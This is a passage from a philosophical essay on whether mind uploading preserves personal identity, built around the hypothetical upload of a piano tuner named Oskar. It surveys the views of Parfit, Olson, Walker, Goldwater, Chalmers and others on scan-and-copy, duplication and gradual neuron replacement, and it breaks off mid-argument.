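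Whether the same is true of the upload depends on what "the right kind of cause" means. The upload believes that Oskar's workshop smelled of felt and glue because Oskar believed it, but the belief reached the upload through chemical fixative, a microscope and a great deal of software. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguished three versions of the theory. The narrow version requires the normal cause, the continued existence of the same brain, so on that version Oskar is dead. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause at all. Oskar has survived on the widest version, and also on the wide version if the scanner works reliably.

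Parfit argued that psychological continuity is no worse for having an abnormal cause. He compared it with artificial eyes: if they gave a blind woman visual experiences as good and as dependable as her old ones, their unusual cause would hardly matter. Shoemaker went further than most and held that a person could move between bodies by "brain-state transfer", in which a machine copies the contents of one brain into another and wipes the first. Peter Unger, who also holds a psychological continuity view, denied that a person could move this way.

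The comparison with eyes shows that information can be just as reliable when it arrives by an unusual route. But Oskar's daughter wants to know whether the upload's memories are of its *own* life, and reliability doesn't settle that, because a biographer can have reliable information about someone else's life.

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Eric Olson uses a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein, who died in 1951, to question whether uploading could bring a person back. Suppose somebody had scanned Wittgenstein's brain shortly before his death. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to question a replica about his work, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough and fears the interrogation would be traumatic. The Austrian society wants the real man, to attract visitors. Yet both societies would apparently do the same thing, which is to load the scan into a computer and start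 the program. So if uploading brings people back, there is no difference between bringing Wittgenstein back and making a replica of him.

A defender of the wider versions can accept this and say that the British plan is impossible, because anyone who runs that scan gets Wittgenstein himself. To get a mere lookalike, they would need a mind that matched his without deriving from it. Olson would object that an original always differs from a copy, as the Rosetta Stone differs from a perfect replica. That is true of stones, but if people are more like books, a good copy may be enough for the person to survive.

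### The pattern view

Some enthusiasts for uploading hold the pattern view, according to which a person, like a book, is a pattern of information or organisation, and any physical thing that carries the pattern carries the person. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The shape stays even though the water is always changing.

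Kenneth Hayworth makes the most concrete argument for something like this view in an essay for the Brain Preservation Foundation. He uses the aneurysm operation, in which cooling halts the brain's activity, to distinguish two things people call the self. The "point-of-view self" is whatever the brain is representing at the moment, and the "memory self" is the circuitry formed by a lifetime of learning, including skills and habits of perception. Because the patient survives even though cooling stops the point-of-view self, Hayworth concludes that survival must depend on the memory self, which cooling leaves intact.

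He adds that the point-of-view self contains surprisingly little that is personal, since Hayworth feeling happy has more in common with his friend John feeling happy than with Hayworth feeling sad. The point-of-view self is also unreliable for detecting loss. Some stroke patients don't notice that they have lost the whole left side of their visual world. He concludes that the memory self distinguishes one person from another, and that it is information a computer could hold.

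The operation supports only part of this. It shows that people can survive for an hour without brain activity if the brain's structure is preserved. But the structure stays in the original brain throughout, so the operation doesn't test whether a person could survive as a copy. Hayworth reasons that the patient survives because his circuits survive, and so a person survives wherever there is a copy of his circuits. This assumes that only the information in the circuits matters, which is the claim in dispute. He also says that science can't tell people which self to identify with, and that each of us must choose. If so, it is hard to see how someone who refuses to upload could be making a factual mistake, let alone dying of "bad philosophy".

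One of Hayworth's own examples, the musician Clive Wearing, is a difficult case for him. Brain damage destroyed Wearing's memories of his past and his ability to form new ones. He filled notebooks with entries announcing that he was conscious for the first time, each crossed out a few minutes later. He had lost much of his memory self, although he could still play the piano. Few people would say that he had died. A pattern theorist can answer that a person survives losing some memories, as a novel survives the loss of a few chapters, but then needs to say how much loss a person can survive.

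Mark Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, makes the comparison with books more exact. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, philosophers say there are twenty *tokens* of a single *type*. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is a lost token, but the play is a type and anyone can still read it. Walker thinks a person is both a token and a type, and that destructive uploading ends the token, meaning this particular embodied individual, but preserves the type.

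To show how much the type matters, Walker imagines aliens who foresee that you will have a massive stroke tonight, which will dull your memory and end your career. They can't prevent it, but they can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Walker says most of the people he asked would choose the replica.

This was an informal poll, and someone might choose the replica for the sake of their family or an unfinished novel. Walker tries to rule that out by stipulating that the choice is purely selfish and that you would rather live with the stroke than die. But under those stipulations, anyone who is sure that the replica is somebody else will pick the stroke. The case shows what people already believe about replicas without showing that they are right, and Walker grants that it won't persuade everyone.

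In another of Walker's stories, scientists discover that alien machines have been vaporising everyone's body each night and leaving a perfect replica in the bed. Walker expects that people would conclude they had lived for years anyway, and would go on looking after their children and using their driving licences. They probably would, but they would react the same way if the originals had died every night. The story still suggests that some of our horror at replacement is just fear of the unfamiliar.

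Walker also argues from law that if courts treated every replica as a new person, a man who expected to survive copying could commit a murder, go through the copying machine and come out legally innocent. That would be a bad rule, but a legislature could hold replicas responsible for what their originals did without deciding that they are the same people, much as a company can inherit the debts of a firm it takes over.

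If Oskar's daughter asked whether her father is alive, Walker would answer that the type is alive and the token isn't. She might reply that this only restates her question, because she wants to know whether the father she knew was the type or the token.

### Whether a person could be sent like a fax

Jonah Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that believers in uploading have to treat the mind as a type. He compares uploading to faxing, in which the original sheet of paper stays where it is and the machine sends instructions for marking another sheet. Uploading also transfers only information, so Goldwater concludes that a mind can be uploaded only if it *is* information. It would have to be an *abstract object*, like a novel, which can exist in many copies at once and survives as long as any of them does. It couldn't be a *concrete particular*, like a painting, which is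 one thing in one place and isn't preserved by a scan if the canvas burns.

If Goldwater is right, even Locke's theory does not show that Oskar would survive uploading. In Locke's example, the prince's soul carries his memories into the cobbler's body. A brain transplant also moves the memories along with the brain that holds them. Uploading transfers only their content, and Goldwater thinks this produces duplicate memories in someone else, unless people are abstract entities.

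That may be too strict, because some things don't fit either description. A chess club can close during a war and start again years later in a different town, with new boards and the old rulebook. It isn't a lump of matter, and because it has a history and can owe people money, it isn't a text either. If people were somewhat like clubs, a person might survive a transfer of information without being an abstract object. But it's unclear whether anything that thinks could be like a club.

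Olson can't take seriously the idea that people are abstract patterns. A human body has countless patterns in it, such as the arrangement of its limbs and the flow of food through its gut, and he asks what could make exactly one of them conscious. Patterns also don't change, whereas people do, for example when they fall asleep. When somebody moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but the square itself doesn't become a circle.

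Goldwater offers replies but doesn't claim that they are decisive. Authors revise novels, so perhaps some abstract objects do change. The puzzle about which pattern is the person resembles an old puzzle about which exact collection of atoms is a table. And a believer in souls can say "I run fast" although only the body runs, so perhaps an abstract person could also act through a body. This last reply works better for running than for thinking. If Oskar's body did his thinking for him, then his body was a thinker, and the scan destroyed it. On a safer version of the pattern view, a person is a particular *instance* of a pattern. Olson doesn't object to this version, but points out that every object is an instance of some pattern, so the view doesn't show how anyone could move into a computer.

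### Animalism

If each of us is a human organism, as animalists hold, then each of us lasts only as long as that organism does.

The animalists' strongest argument starts with the human animal that was sitting in Oskar's chair before the scan. It had a healthy brain, and it seems odd to deny that it could think. If Oskar was something other than the animal, there were two thinkers in the chair with exactly the same thoughts. Oskar also couldn't have told which one he was, because any reason he found for believing he wasn't the animal would have convinced the animal too. It is simpler to say that he was the animal. Animalism also fits the ordinary belief that each of us was once a foetus, although no adult has any psychological continuity with a twelve-week foetus.

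The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main ways of resisting the argument. One is to deny that human animals think, but then it is hard to see how any animal could think. The other is to say that the word "I" refers only to persons, so that when the animal thinks "I am a person", it is thinking something true about Oskar, not something false about itself. This second reply is ingenious, but it still implies that there are two thinkers in the chair, Oskar and the animal.

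Many opponents of animalism accept that there are two things in the chair, an animal and a person, and try to show that such pairs are ordinary. A statue and its clay occupy the same space, but squashing the statue destroys it and leaves the clay. Perhaps an animal *constitutes* a person as clay constitutes a statue, and a computer could come to constitute that person instead. Olson replies that this only asserts that a person can change from flesh to silicon by a transfer of information, without explaining how.

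He compares uploading with the resurrection of the dead. Even if there is a next world where people psychologically like us live, it isn't clear how someone who has rotted in a grave on Earth could be one of them. Similarly, there might be conscious people in computers, but Oskar might be unable to become one, because it isn't clear how he could be destroyed in one place and go on existing in another.

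Olson himself thinks a person couldn't survive uploading, because people are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, as living bodies largely do, but not all at once, so a shoe can't be sent by telegraph. He thinks this rule follows from a deeper one, that a thing must help cause its own continued existence. Food and doctors can help keep an organism alive, but they can't be the whole cause of its survival. In scan-and-copy, the organism is cut into slices and the machinery alone produces the upload.

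This argument is persuasive about shoes and organisms. A watch that a jeweller takes apart and puts back together isn't an exception to the rule, since its parts are still there. To reject Olson's conclusion, someone has to hold that people are either not material things or material things of a very unusual kind. Neither view is absurd, but each needs an argument other than "the upload remembers being Oskar".

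The transplant that made psychological continuity so attractive is the hardest case for animalists. They have to say that the surgeons gave another man a new brain, while Oskar stayed behind with an empty head. Most animalists admit that this sounds wrong. Some ask us to imagine a patient with a fatal brain tumour who receives a healthy donated brain. He loses all his memories and plans, but it isn't obvious that he has died, and if he hasn't, people don't always go where their brains go. Others say that a brain being moved between skulls is a human organism reduced to a very small size, so Oskar does go with it. Even on this view, he can't go into the computer, because no organism survives the scan.

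### The same brain

Another view that fits the transplant case is that people go where their brains go because they need those particular brains to survive. Some philosophers hold that each of us is a brain, or part of one. Others, such as Unger, hold that a person's mental capacities must continue and that the same brain must sustain them throughout, which amounts to requiring the normal cause. On either version, Oskar wakes up after the transplant, but destructive scan-and-copy kills him.

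Parfit compared attachment to one's own brain with attachment to a wedding ring. Someone may prefer the original ring to a perfect replica, but only for sentimental reasons. The comparison assumes what it needs to show, that a person can exist without their original brain as an owner can exist without a ring. If Oskar was his brain, or couldn't exist without it, then he ceased to exist when he lost it in the scanner.

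People who think we are brains need to say how much of the brain has to last, and in what condition. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing a whole hemisphere, and their patients survive, so half a brain can be enough. Replacing the brain bit by bit raises the question more sharply. The case is harder when the tissue survives but the mind doesn't. Suppose a machine erases everything Oskar ever learned and gives him accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. On this view, the patient is still Oskar, with delusions about his past.

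The philosopher Bernard Williams made that verdict easier to believe with a thought experiment. If someone told you that you would be tortured tomorrow, you would be frightened. If they added that your memories would first be replaced with someone else's, you would probably be more frightened. This suggests you expect to be there for the torture. But the victim is called "you" throughout the story, and a listener may expect to be there only because of that wording.

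### An unbroken stream of consciousness

Many people who fear the scanner worry that their experience will end and somebody else will wake up, not that they will lose tissue. On this view, a person lasts exactly as long as a single stream of experience, and memory and character matter little. Schechtman (2017), in *Personal identity*, describes related "minimalist" accounts, which hold that identity consists in the continuation of bare sentience.

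The view is attractive because it is hard to imagine dying in the middle of an experience. Suppose you are listening to a long note on a cello while your memories fade one after another. You are still hearing the note, so it seems plain that you still exist. Chalmers calls continuity of consciousness an extremely strong basis for saying that a person continues, especially when other kinds of psychological continuity accompany it.

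Destructive scan-and-copy breaks the stream of consciousness. Oskar's last experience comes before the fixative, and the upload's first comes a week later, so on this view Oskar is dead. But dreamless sleep seems to break the stream as well, so if a gap in experience is fatal, people die whenever they sleep without dreaming.

Someone who holds the view might deny that sleep contains any gaps in experience. Some researchers suspect that faint experience continues even in dreamless sleep, and the fact that sleepers don't remember it doesn't rule it out. General anaesthesia is harder to explain this way, and Hayworth's cooled patients are harder still. If their experience stopped, the view implies that the operation killed somebody, which is hard to accept.

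The usual repair is to require only a continuing capacity for consciousness. A sleeping brain has that capacity because it can wake up. A cooled brain arguably has it too, since it is intact and needs only warmth and blood. Oskar's brain lost it at some point between being chemically fixed and being cut up, and the files that remained on a disk had no capacity for experience. An optimist could object that the files only needed a computer, as the cooled brain only needed warming, but the cooled brain had been conscious before and the files never had. So Oskar probably dies on the repaired view as well. The repair also gives up most of what made the view attractive, because what lasts through the night is now a working brain rather than consciousness itself.

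### The immaterial soul

For much of history, the most common view has been that each of us is, or has, an immaterial soul. Philosophers call theories like this nonreductionist. PhilPapers' *Theories of personal identity* explains that, on such theories, identity isn't just a matter of facts about brains, bodies or mental events.

Oskar's daughter could learn every physical detail of the scan, and everything the upload thinks and feels, and still wonder whether it is her father. If there is a true answer, it seems to be a further fact beyond all of these, and a soul would supply it. But her uncertainty doesn't show that there is a soul, because a question can also stay open when its words are vague. Someone could know everything about the chess club and still wonder whether it is the same club that closed for the war.

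If Oskar had a soul, the scanner didn't record it. Walker points out that a computer might still have a soul, but not because of anything the engineers took from Oskar. Goldwater adds that a soul could in principle move from one body to another and still be impossible to upload, as a sheet of paper can be posted but not faxed. The upload is therefore Oskar only if his soul moved there by itself or God sent it. On most religious versions of the soul theory, Oskar has survived somewhere else, and the upload his daughter is talking to is a different person.

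Locke saw the main difficulty with the soul theory. If your soul had once belonged to a soldier at the siege of Troy but brought no memories with it, you would have no more reason to think of yourself as that soldier than as anyone else who was there. And if souls carry no memories, they could change places every night and nobody would know. If they do carry memories, it is strange that damage to Clive Wearing's brain destroyed so many of his. Believers in souls often answer that the soul uses the brain as a pianist uses a piano, and that even a good pianist sounds bad on a broken one. But the upload performs as well as Oskar did, whether or not it has a soul.

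People who hope to upload seldom believe in souls, but they may still want the kind of survival that a soul would provide. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that their reason for wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is a further fact, while their reason for thinking it possible depends on the opposing view, that identity is a matter of patterns.

### One self, or none

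The remaining answers remove the question by denying that there are many separate, lasting people for it to be about.

Arnold Zuboff's 1990 paper *One Self* defends a view he calls universalism. He argues that a pain is mine because of the immediate way I feel it, and that every pain is immediate in this way to whoever feels it. He concludes that every experience is mine in the only sense that counts, and that all conscious beings are the same self. On his view, this self mistakes itself for many because no single brain has access to all its experiences.

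He supported this with an argument about probability. In a hotel with a vast number of sleeping guests, the staff wake either everybody or one guest chosen by lottery. A guest who wakes up should bet heavily that they woke everybody, since otherwise she would almost certainly still be asleep. On the ordinary view of people, Zuboff says, your existence is like winning that lottery, because it depended on one particular sperm meeting one particular egg, and on a similar accident in every generation before. If universalism is true, you would have existed whoever was born, so he concludes that your existence is strong evidence for universalism over the ordinary view.

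On this view, Oskar survives uploading, but he would also have survived without it, because he is also his daughter and everyone else. By the same reasoning, neither mass uploading nor a war could kill anyone. Hayworth mentions a similar possibility, that people who identify with the point-of-view self "truly are each other", and gives it some weight.

Both of Zuboff's arguments are weaker than they look. Everyone who says "here" means a place that is immediately present to them, but they are not all in the same place. Similarly, all experiences might be "mine" to someone without all belonging to one self. The lottery argument has a different problem. A sleeping guest already exists and can miss being woken, but nobody existed beforehand who could miss being born. If a different sperm had reached the egg, a different person might now be marvelling at the odds, and no one would have lost the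 lottery. Zuboff's defenders think this objection overlooks how improbable one's own existence is from the inside, so the dispute becomes one about the theory of probability.

When David Hume looked inside himself, he found particular perceptions, such as heat, love or pain, but never anything that had them. He concluded that a person is only a bundle of perceptions. Many Buddhist philosophers also deny that there is a lasting self, and Unger published a paper called *I do not Exist*. On the strictest version of this view, there was only a long series of mental events, first in a brain and later in a machine, and never an Oskar who could get into the computer or fail to.

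If nobody lasts over time, a person no more survives breakfast than a scan, so this view may offer little reassurance about uploading. Most people who accept it still make dentist's appointments, so they must regard some series of events as close enough to a lasting person for practical purposes. They then have to decide whether Oskar's series, which includes the scan, is one of those. That decision depends on what they think is worth caring about rather than on who is the same person as whom.

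### Which disagreements experiments could settle

The table assumes an accurate, conscious upload and a scan that destroys the brain.

| Theory | What has to continue | Does Oskar survive as the upload? | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, normal cause | A chain of mental states kept up by the same brain | No | Why an unusual but reliable cause should be fatal |
| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause | A chain of mental states, by any dependable route | Yes | Reviving Wittgenstein and making a replica are the same act |
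| Pattern view | The information or organisation | Yes; for Walker, as a type but not as a token | Patterns don't seem to think or change |
| Animalism | The living organism | No | Oskar's brain moves and Oskar stays behind |
| Same brain | Enough of the brain | No | The brain survives with somebody else's memories |
| Unbroken stream | Experience without a gap | No | Dreamless sleep and anaesthesia |
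| Continuing capacity for consciousness | Something able to be conscious | Probably not | Whether stored data could count |
| Soul | The same immaterial soul | Only if the soul goes there | Souls could change places unnoticed |
| Universalism | Any conscious being | Yes, and without the upload too | Nobody could ever die while anyone was conscious |
| No lasting selves | Nothing does | There was no lasting Oskar to survive | Ordinary concern about tomorrow |

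Some of these entries depend on facts about brains. If scans missed physical details that store memories or character, the upload would be less continuous with Oskar than assumed in the table, and even an optimist might say he was gone. Better ways of detecting experience could show whether the stream of consciousness stops in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Neuroscientists might also find out how little of a brain can keep someone conscious, which anyone who thinks we are brains would need to know. And if neurons always turn out to behave exactly as physics and chemistry predict, it is hard to see what a soul would contribute to thinking.

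No experiment will show whether psychological continuity must have its normal cause to preserve identity, whether Oskar was an organism or something more like a text, or whether a soul that has no effects went into the machine. The uploads' reports didn't help Oskar's daughter with these questions either.

Some of these disputes may have no single right answer. Many philosophers think that objects extend through time as well as space, so that a person's childhood is a part of him much as his foot is. Most of them also hold that any collection of parts makes up a whole. If they are right, one object consists of Oskar's seventy-four years followed by the upload's existence, and another ends in the scanner. Before the scan, both sat in the same chair and thought the same thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in such cases the word "I" may not refer to just one object.

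Olson thinks this is probably the best defence of uploading, but he doubts it succeeds. The longer object exists, but so does an object made up of Oskar's life up to the scan and his dentist's life after it, and nobody would take comfort in surviving as that. To count the longer object as a person, a defender of uploading has to show that its later part is related to its earlier part as a person's future is to his past. Olson's test is whether Oskar had the same kind of selfish reason to care about the upload as he had to care about himself.

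## Whether duplicates or gradual replacement change the answer

Oskar's case has been simple so far because the laboratory made only one upload and the scan destroyed his brain. But the scan produced a set of files, which a technician could run twice. Suppose two uploads wake up on the same morning, A on a computer in Tampere and B on a computer in Porto. Each remembers a lifetime of tuning pianos, claims to be Oskar, and asks for his daughter.

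### Two uploads of one man

Philosophers have turned this situation into an argument against uploading in general, including the ordinary case with one upload:

1. If A is Oskar and B is Oskar, then A is B.
2. A is not B.
3. So A and B are not both Oskar.
4. If either of them is Oskar, both are.
5. So neither of them is Oskar.
6. Whether A is Oskar does not depend on whether anybody also started B.
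7. So A would not have been Oskar even as the only upload.

The argument begins with a rule of logic for numerical identity: if x = y and x = z, then y = z. It is also hard to deny that A and B are distinct, since by lunchtime A may have heard a piano that B hasn't, and somebody could delete B while A carried on. Olson points out that they have equal claims to be the original person because both got their minds from that person in the same way, so nothing could make only one of them the original. A believer in souls could say that Oskar's soul went to Porto, but nobody could check, including the man in Porto. The argument also uses the claim that B can't affect who A is, and Torres's argument against uploading needed the same principle.

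In a version Chalmers gives, a laboratory scans a man called Dave without harming him and starts an upload, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave, unlike DigiDave, has a right to Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave. If so, DigiDave is somebody else. But the upload would have been the same if the scan had killed Dave, and it is hard to see how killing Dave could turn somebody else into him. So Dave doesn't survive destructive uploading.

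This version doesn't require the two candidates to have equal claims, but like the argument about A and B, it assumes that what happens to one candidate can't change who the other is.

### Making survival depend on the competition

Many psychological theorists, including Shoemaker, reject that assumption. They add a condition, so that a later person is you if she is psychologically continuous with you *and nobody else is*. A single upload would then be Oskar, while A and B would be new people who wrongly believe they are him.

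This removes the contradiction but has strange results. Suppose A wakes up on Monday, alone, and is Oskar. On Thursday the technician in Porto starts B from the stored files. On a strict reading of the condition, Oskar ceases to exist on Thursday, although nothing has happened to the computer in Tampere and A is still running. A defender could apply the condition only to uploads that start together, but would then have to say how close together they must start, and why.

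Olson calls it arbitrary to say that an upload preserves a person only if there is no second upload. A second upload has no effect on the first, so he finds it mysterious how it could stop the first from preserving anybody. The only explanation offered is that surviving as both uploads would be contradictory, and he doubts that logic alone could prevent a person from surviving.

The condition is even harder to believe when the scan is harmless. The scan might feel no worse than an MRI, but it would still lead to two people who are psychologically continuous with the patient, so the patient would cease to exist and someone new would get off the table and drive home in his car. Olson adds that, for all he knows, Martians are scanning his brain right now. If they ran the result, he would cease to exist mid-sentence, someone new would finish the sentence, and no one would notice.

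Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory handles a harmless scan better. On this theory, a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. After a harmless scan, Oskar is the man on the table, who has his body as well as his mind. After a destructive scan, he is the upload, because there is no better candidate. If A and B are equally close to him, he is neither of them.

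Olson asks anyone who treats the cases differently in this way why Oskar's body should matter when there are two candidates, if he can survive without it. One answer is that a body might count in someone's favour without being essential, just as a firm might favour an applicant who speaks Finnish without requiring the language. But a firm decides who gets a job, and survival doesn't seem to be anyone's decision.

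Chalmers also notes the objection that the theory makes a person's survival depend too much on things outside them. Suppose the scan leaves Oskar fatally ill, and he dies on Wednesday. If the laboratory starts the upload on Tuesday, the upload is a new person, because Oskar is still alive. If the laboratory waits until Thursday, the theory seems to imply that the same program on the same machine *is* Oskar. It would be odd if his survival depended on that two-day delay.

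Some oddity of this kind may be unavoidable, however, even without uploading. Epilepsy patients can survive the removal of a whole hemisphere of the brain. Suppose surgeons transplant Oskar's two hemispheres into two empty skulls, and both patients wake up remembering his life. The argument about A and B then implies that neither patient is Oskar, and therefore that he wouldn't have survived if only one hemisphere had been transplanted. Yet one hemisphere seems to be enough for survival when the other is destroyed. Anyone who thinks that people go where their brains go must either accept that survival can depend on what happens to the other hemisphere or find some other fault in the argument. Animalists have an easier reply, because they can say that the epilepsy patient survives as the same organism and that a transplanted hemisphere takes no organism with it.

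So the possibility of duplicates is not a special difficulty for uploading. Olson, who thinks uploading wouldn't preserve anyone, agrees. He points out that *Star Trek*'s teleporter faces the same difficulty, though it involves no computer people. He thinks the difficulty stems from a deeper problem, which is that material things can't travel as information.

### Two men in one chair

David Lewis accepted the logic of the argument but held that if there will be two uploads, two people were sitting in Oskar's chair all along.

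This claim relies on the view that people have temporal parts, or stages, such as a childhood. For Lewis, a person is a series of stages, all psychologically connected to one another, that isn't part of any longer series of that kind. After the double upload there are two such series, one running from Oskar's birth to the computer in Tampere and the other from the same birth to Porto. They share seventy-four years, as two railway lines, in Olson's comparison, can share a track before they diverge. On this view, the name "Oskar" belonged to two people from the start, so no one person has become two.

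On this view, the number of people who sat down to breakfast in 1990 depends on what a technician does decades later. A defender can reply that we often describe the past in terms of later events, as when we say that a woman met her future husband in 1990. We could also still say that one man was at the table, because the two men shared every stage they had at the time, just as someone who walks across a stretch of railway shared by two lines crosses only one track.

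That deals with the counting, but it doesn't help Oskar much. When he thinks "I hope I wake up in Tampere", two men are thinking it, and only one of them will wake up there. Neither can single himself out beforehand, because they share every thought.

The proposal also leaves open the main question about uploading. A pessimist could accept that people have temporal parts and can share stages, and still deny that the stages in Tampere are connected to Oskar's earlier stages in the right way.

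Walker's *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature* rejects Lewis's account, which it calls "multiple occupancy", and uses the distinction between types and tokens instead. If people are types, A and B can be two tokens of one person, as two volumes can be copies of one novel. Goldwater thinks believers in uploading need this kind of view. It avoids the contradiction, but it also implies that deleting B would kill nobody as long as A was running, which B might dispute.

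### Letting a person branch

Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley hold a view known as branching identity. They accept that A and B both continue Oskar, with equal claims to be him, even though A and B are different people. Most of the other replies try to avoid this conclusion.

Cerullo's main evidence comes from epilepsy patients whose surgeons cut the fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres. In some experiments, each hemisphere then behaves as if it had its own mind. Since a patient can survive with either hemisphere alone, Cerullo concludes that both minds continue the patient's consciousness. He sets a cautious threshold, counting something as a branch only if it has at least half of the original's psychological structure. Not everyone agrees that these patients have two minds. Each hemisphere is also still living brain tissue, so even if the operations show that a person can divide, they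 might not show that one can be copied.

Cerullo also recommends destructive scanning for anyone who wants to live longer, because a harmless scan leaves one branch in a biological body, where it will eventually die. His own theory gives this advice little support. If both branches are Oskar's future, a harmless scan gives him everything that a destructive one does, and one of his branches gets some extra years at home. Destroying the brain would prevent a later death only by preventing those years too.

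The hardest question for the view is what "identity" now means. If A and B are both numerically identical to Oskar, they are identical to each other, which nobody believes. Wiley answers that identity was never transitive, so A and B can each be Oskar without being each other. But transitivity is part of what philosophers mean by numerical identity, so a relation that lacks it is a different relation, though it may be as interesting as identity or more so.

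Chalmers describes a more careful version, based on Parfit's work. Dave *survives as* both BioDave and DigiDave but isn't identical to either, and survival is what he should care about. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply to the case in which the original lives on. But if Dave has survived twice, it is no longer obvious why only BioDave should keep Dave's rights, such as ownership of his house.

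### Asking the question backwards

Wiley offered another solution in an online discussion with Alexey Turchin, who had drawn up a map of theories of identity. He thought Turchin was wrong to ask "Will some future person be me?", because answering it means choosing between A and B, and nothing can justify the choice. He argued that we should only ask, "Was that past person me?" Both A and B can answer yes, because each has just one past. He compared this to a line that splits into two branches, one curving smoothly to the left and the other to the right. Nobody coming up the line can say which branch *is* the line, but it is easy to trace the way back from either branch.

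Turchin replied that he asks about the future because he has to make decisions and wants to know what he will experience next. He also doubted a test that depends on looking back, because an impostor who claims to be Napoleon and knows something of Napoleon's life and last days would pass it. He added that he will never remember most moments of his life, so if a moment belongs to him only when someone later remembers it, those moments are dead ends and he dies a thousand times a day.

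The false Napoleon and the forgotten moments are serious objections to a test of memory alone, but psychological theorists can answer both. The impostor's beliefs don't come from Napoleon's experiences in the right way, and a chain of other mental states still links a forgotten afternoon to the present. Wiley may not be able to use these answers, because his essay *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* characterises identity by the memories a person has in the present moment. It doesn't require psychological continuity over time, so he cannot appeal to the chain.

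Turchin's point about decisions is harder to answer. When Oskar is about to sign the consent form, he wants to know whether to expect to wake up. Wiley suggested he ask whether the future person, looking back, will perceive Oskar as his former self. Oskar already knows that the uploads will, but they would do so even if they were new people with his memories, so he can't tell from the answer whether he will survive.

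Looking backwards doesn't always avoid the choice either. If engineers could merge Oskar's upload with his sister's into a single mind, that mind would have two pasts, and the question "Was that past person me?" would be as awkward for it as the question about the future is for Oskar.

### One per cent a month

Many people who would never have their brain scanned for uploading think gradual replacement might be safe. It creates no file that could be run twice, and Olson agrees that a troubling case of duplication would be much harder to construct.

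Chalmers's argument for survival supposes that surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Call him Dave₀ before they start, Dave₁ after the first month, and so on up to Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left. The argument is then short:

For every n from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ = Daveₙ. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ = Dave₀.

The conclusion follows from the same rule that caused the problem with two uploads, but here the rule supports the optimist. To avoid the conclusion, a pessimist has to say that at least one of the monthly operations produces a new person. Chalmers then divides that operation into smaller ones, down to single neurons if necessary, until the pessimist has to say that replacing one neuron can kill a person. That would be alarming, since neurons also die in ordinary life.

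A pessimist might instead say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave fades away over the hundred months, as many things do, without dying at any particular moment. Chalmers finds this hard to accept for people, and he asks why the normal replacement of matter in our brains wouldn't be slowly killing all of us too. But a living cell takes in new molecules and makes them part of itself, whereas the surgeons remove the cell. An animalist can reasonably say that normal replacement is how an organism stays alive, while the surgery takes away one of its parts.

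Chalmers also argues from consciousness. Suppose Dave is awake throughout, and that changing a neuron or two never interrupts his experience. Then his consciousness is continuous from each moment to the next, and so over the whole process. It is therefore a single stream, and Dave has survived. This is persuasive if a continuing stream of consciousness is enough for survival. Wiley, who is at least as optimistic as Chalmers about uploading, doubts that identity depends on such a stream. He argues that some medical cases should by all accounts destroy it, yet we don't treat the patients as new people. Those cases show that a person can survive a break in the stream, but not that a person could die while it continues, so Chalmers's argument may still stand.

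Chalmers argues that Dave survives slow replacement, then speeds the process up. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours, minutes, or perhaps seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, and if Dave survives that, he survives destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are essential because they pass Dave's identity from the old brain to the new one. People say something similar about the ship of Theseus, which sailors replace plank by plank. Most would call the result the same ship, but would call a duplicate built from scratch a new one. Chalmers isn't sure how much this tells us about people, because what to call a ship may be a matter of words, while whether someone survives seems to be more than that.

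He reaches no settled view, but is inclined to think that people would survive destructive uploading, though he would hesitate to try it. He is "reasonably confident" that they would survive gradual uploading, and certain that it is the safest kind. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which suggests that their verdicts depend heavily on their theories of personal identity. Asked about the teletransporter, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% chose death. Among those with a psychological view of identity, 67% chose survival and 22% death, compared with 12% and 70% among those with a biological view.

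Chalmers also predicts that gradual uploading would convince most people that it preserves the person, because their uploaded friends and relatives would seem the same as before. He is probably right, but this conviction would be no better evidence of survival than the testimony of uploads made by scanning. If gradual replacement does kill people, the mistake would be even harder to suspect, because there would be no body and no obvious time of death.

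### A person who has to jump

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both methods. If a person moved from a brain to a computer at the moment of uploading, they argue, the person would have to travel faster than we have ever known a person to travel. The person would also have to skip the places in between, and nothing else we know of moves like that. They think that the same issues arise for gradual uploading, and that it probably doesn't preserve people either.

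Their objection is good if a person is a material thing with a location. Someone who thinks a person is more like a novel will answer that nothing has to jump, because printing a novel in Porto doesn't require it to travel from Tampere.

It is less clear that the objection works against gradual replacement. When a device takes over from a neuron, the neuron's job moves to a slightly different place without crossing the space between. But Dave need not jump with it, just as a firm doesn't jump when a new bookkeeper at the next desk takes over the accounts. If most of his brain stays where it is while one small part changes, he can stay where he is too.

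Olson reports a related argument from Corabi and Schneider, who hold that material things can't have gaps in their existence. Yet Oskar doesn't seem to exist anywhere during the week between the scan and the upload. Olson says he can't follow their argument that such gaps are impossible. He suspects that if they are, it is because a thing has to help cause its own continued existence, which it can't do while it doesn't exist. Gradual replacement has no gap, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

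### Three steps from slow replacement to the scanner

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2016), Wiley and Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, argue that it is inconsistent to trust gradual replacement and fear scan-and-copy. To make the comparison as close as possible, they assume that both methods work perfectly and produce exactly the same object, an artificial brain made of billions of artificial neurons. They then connect the two with a third method, instant replacement. It uses the same kind of devices as gradual replacement, one next to each neuron, but they all take over at once.

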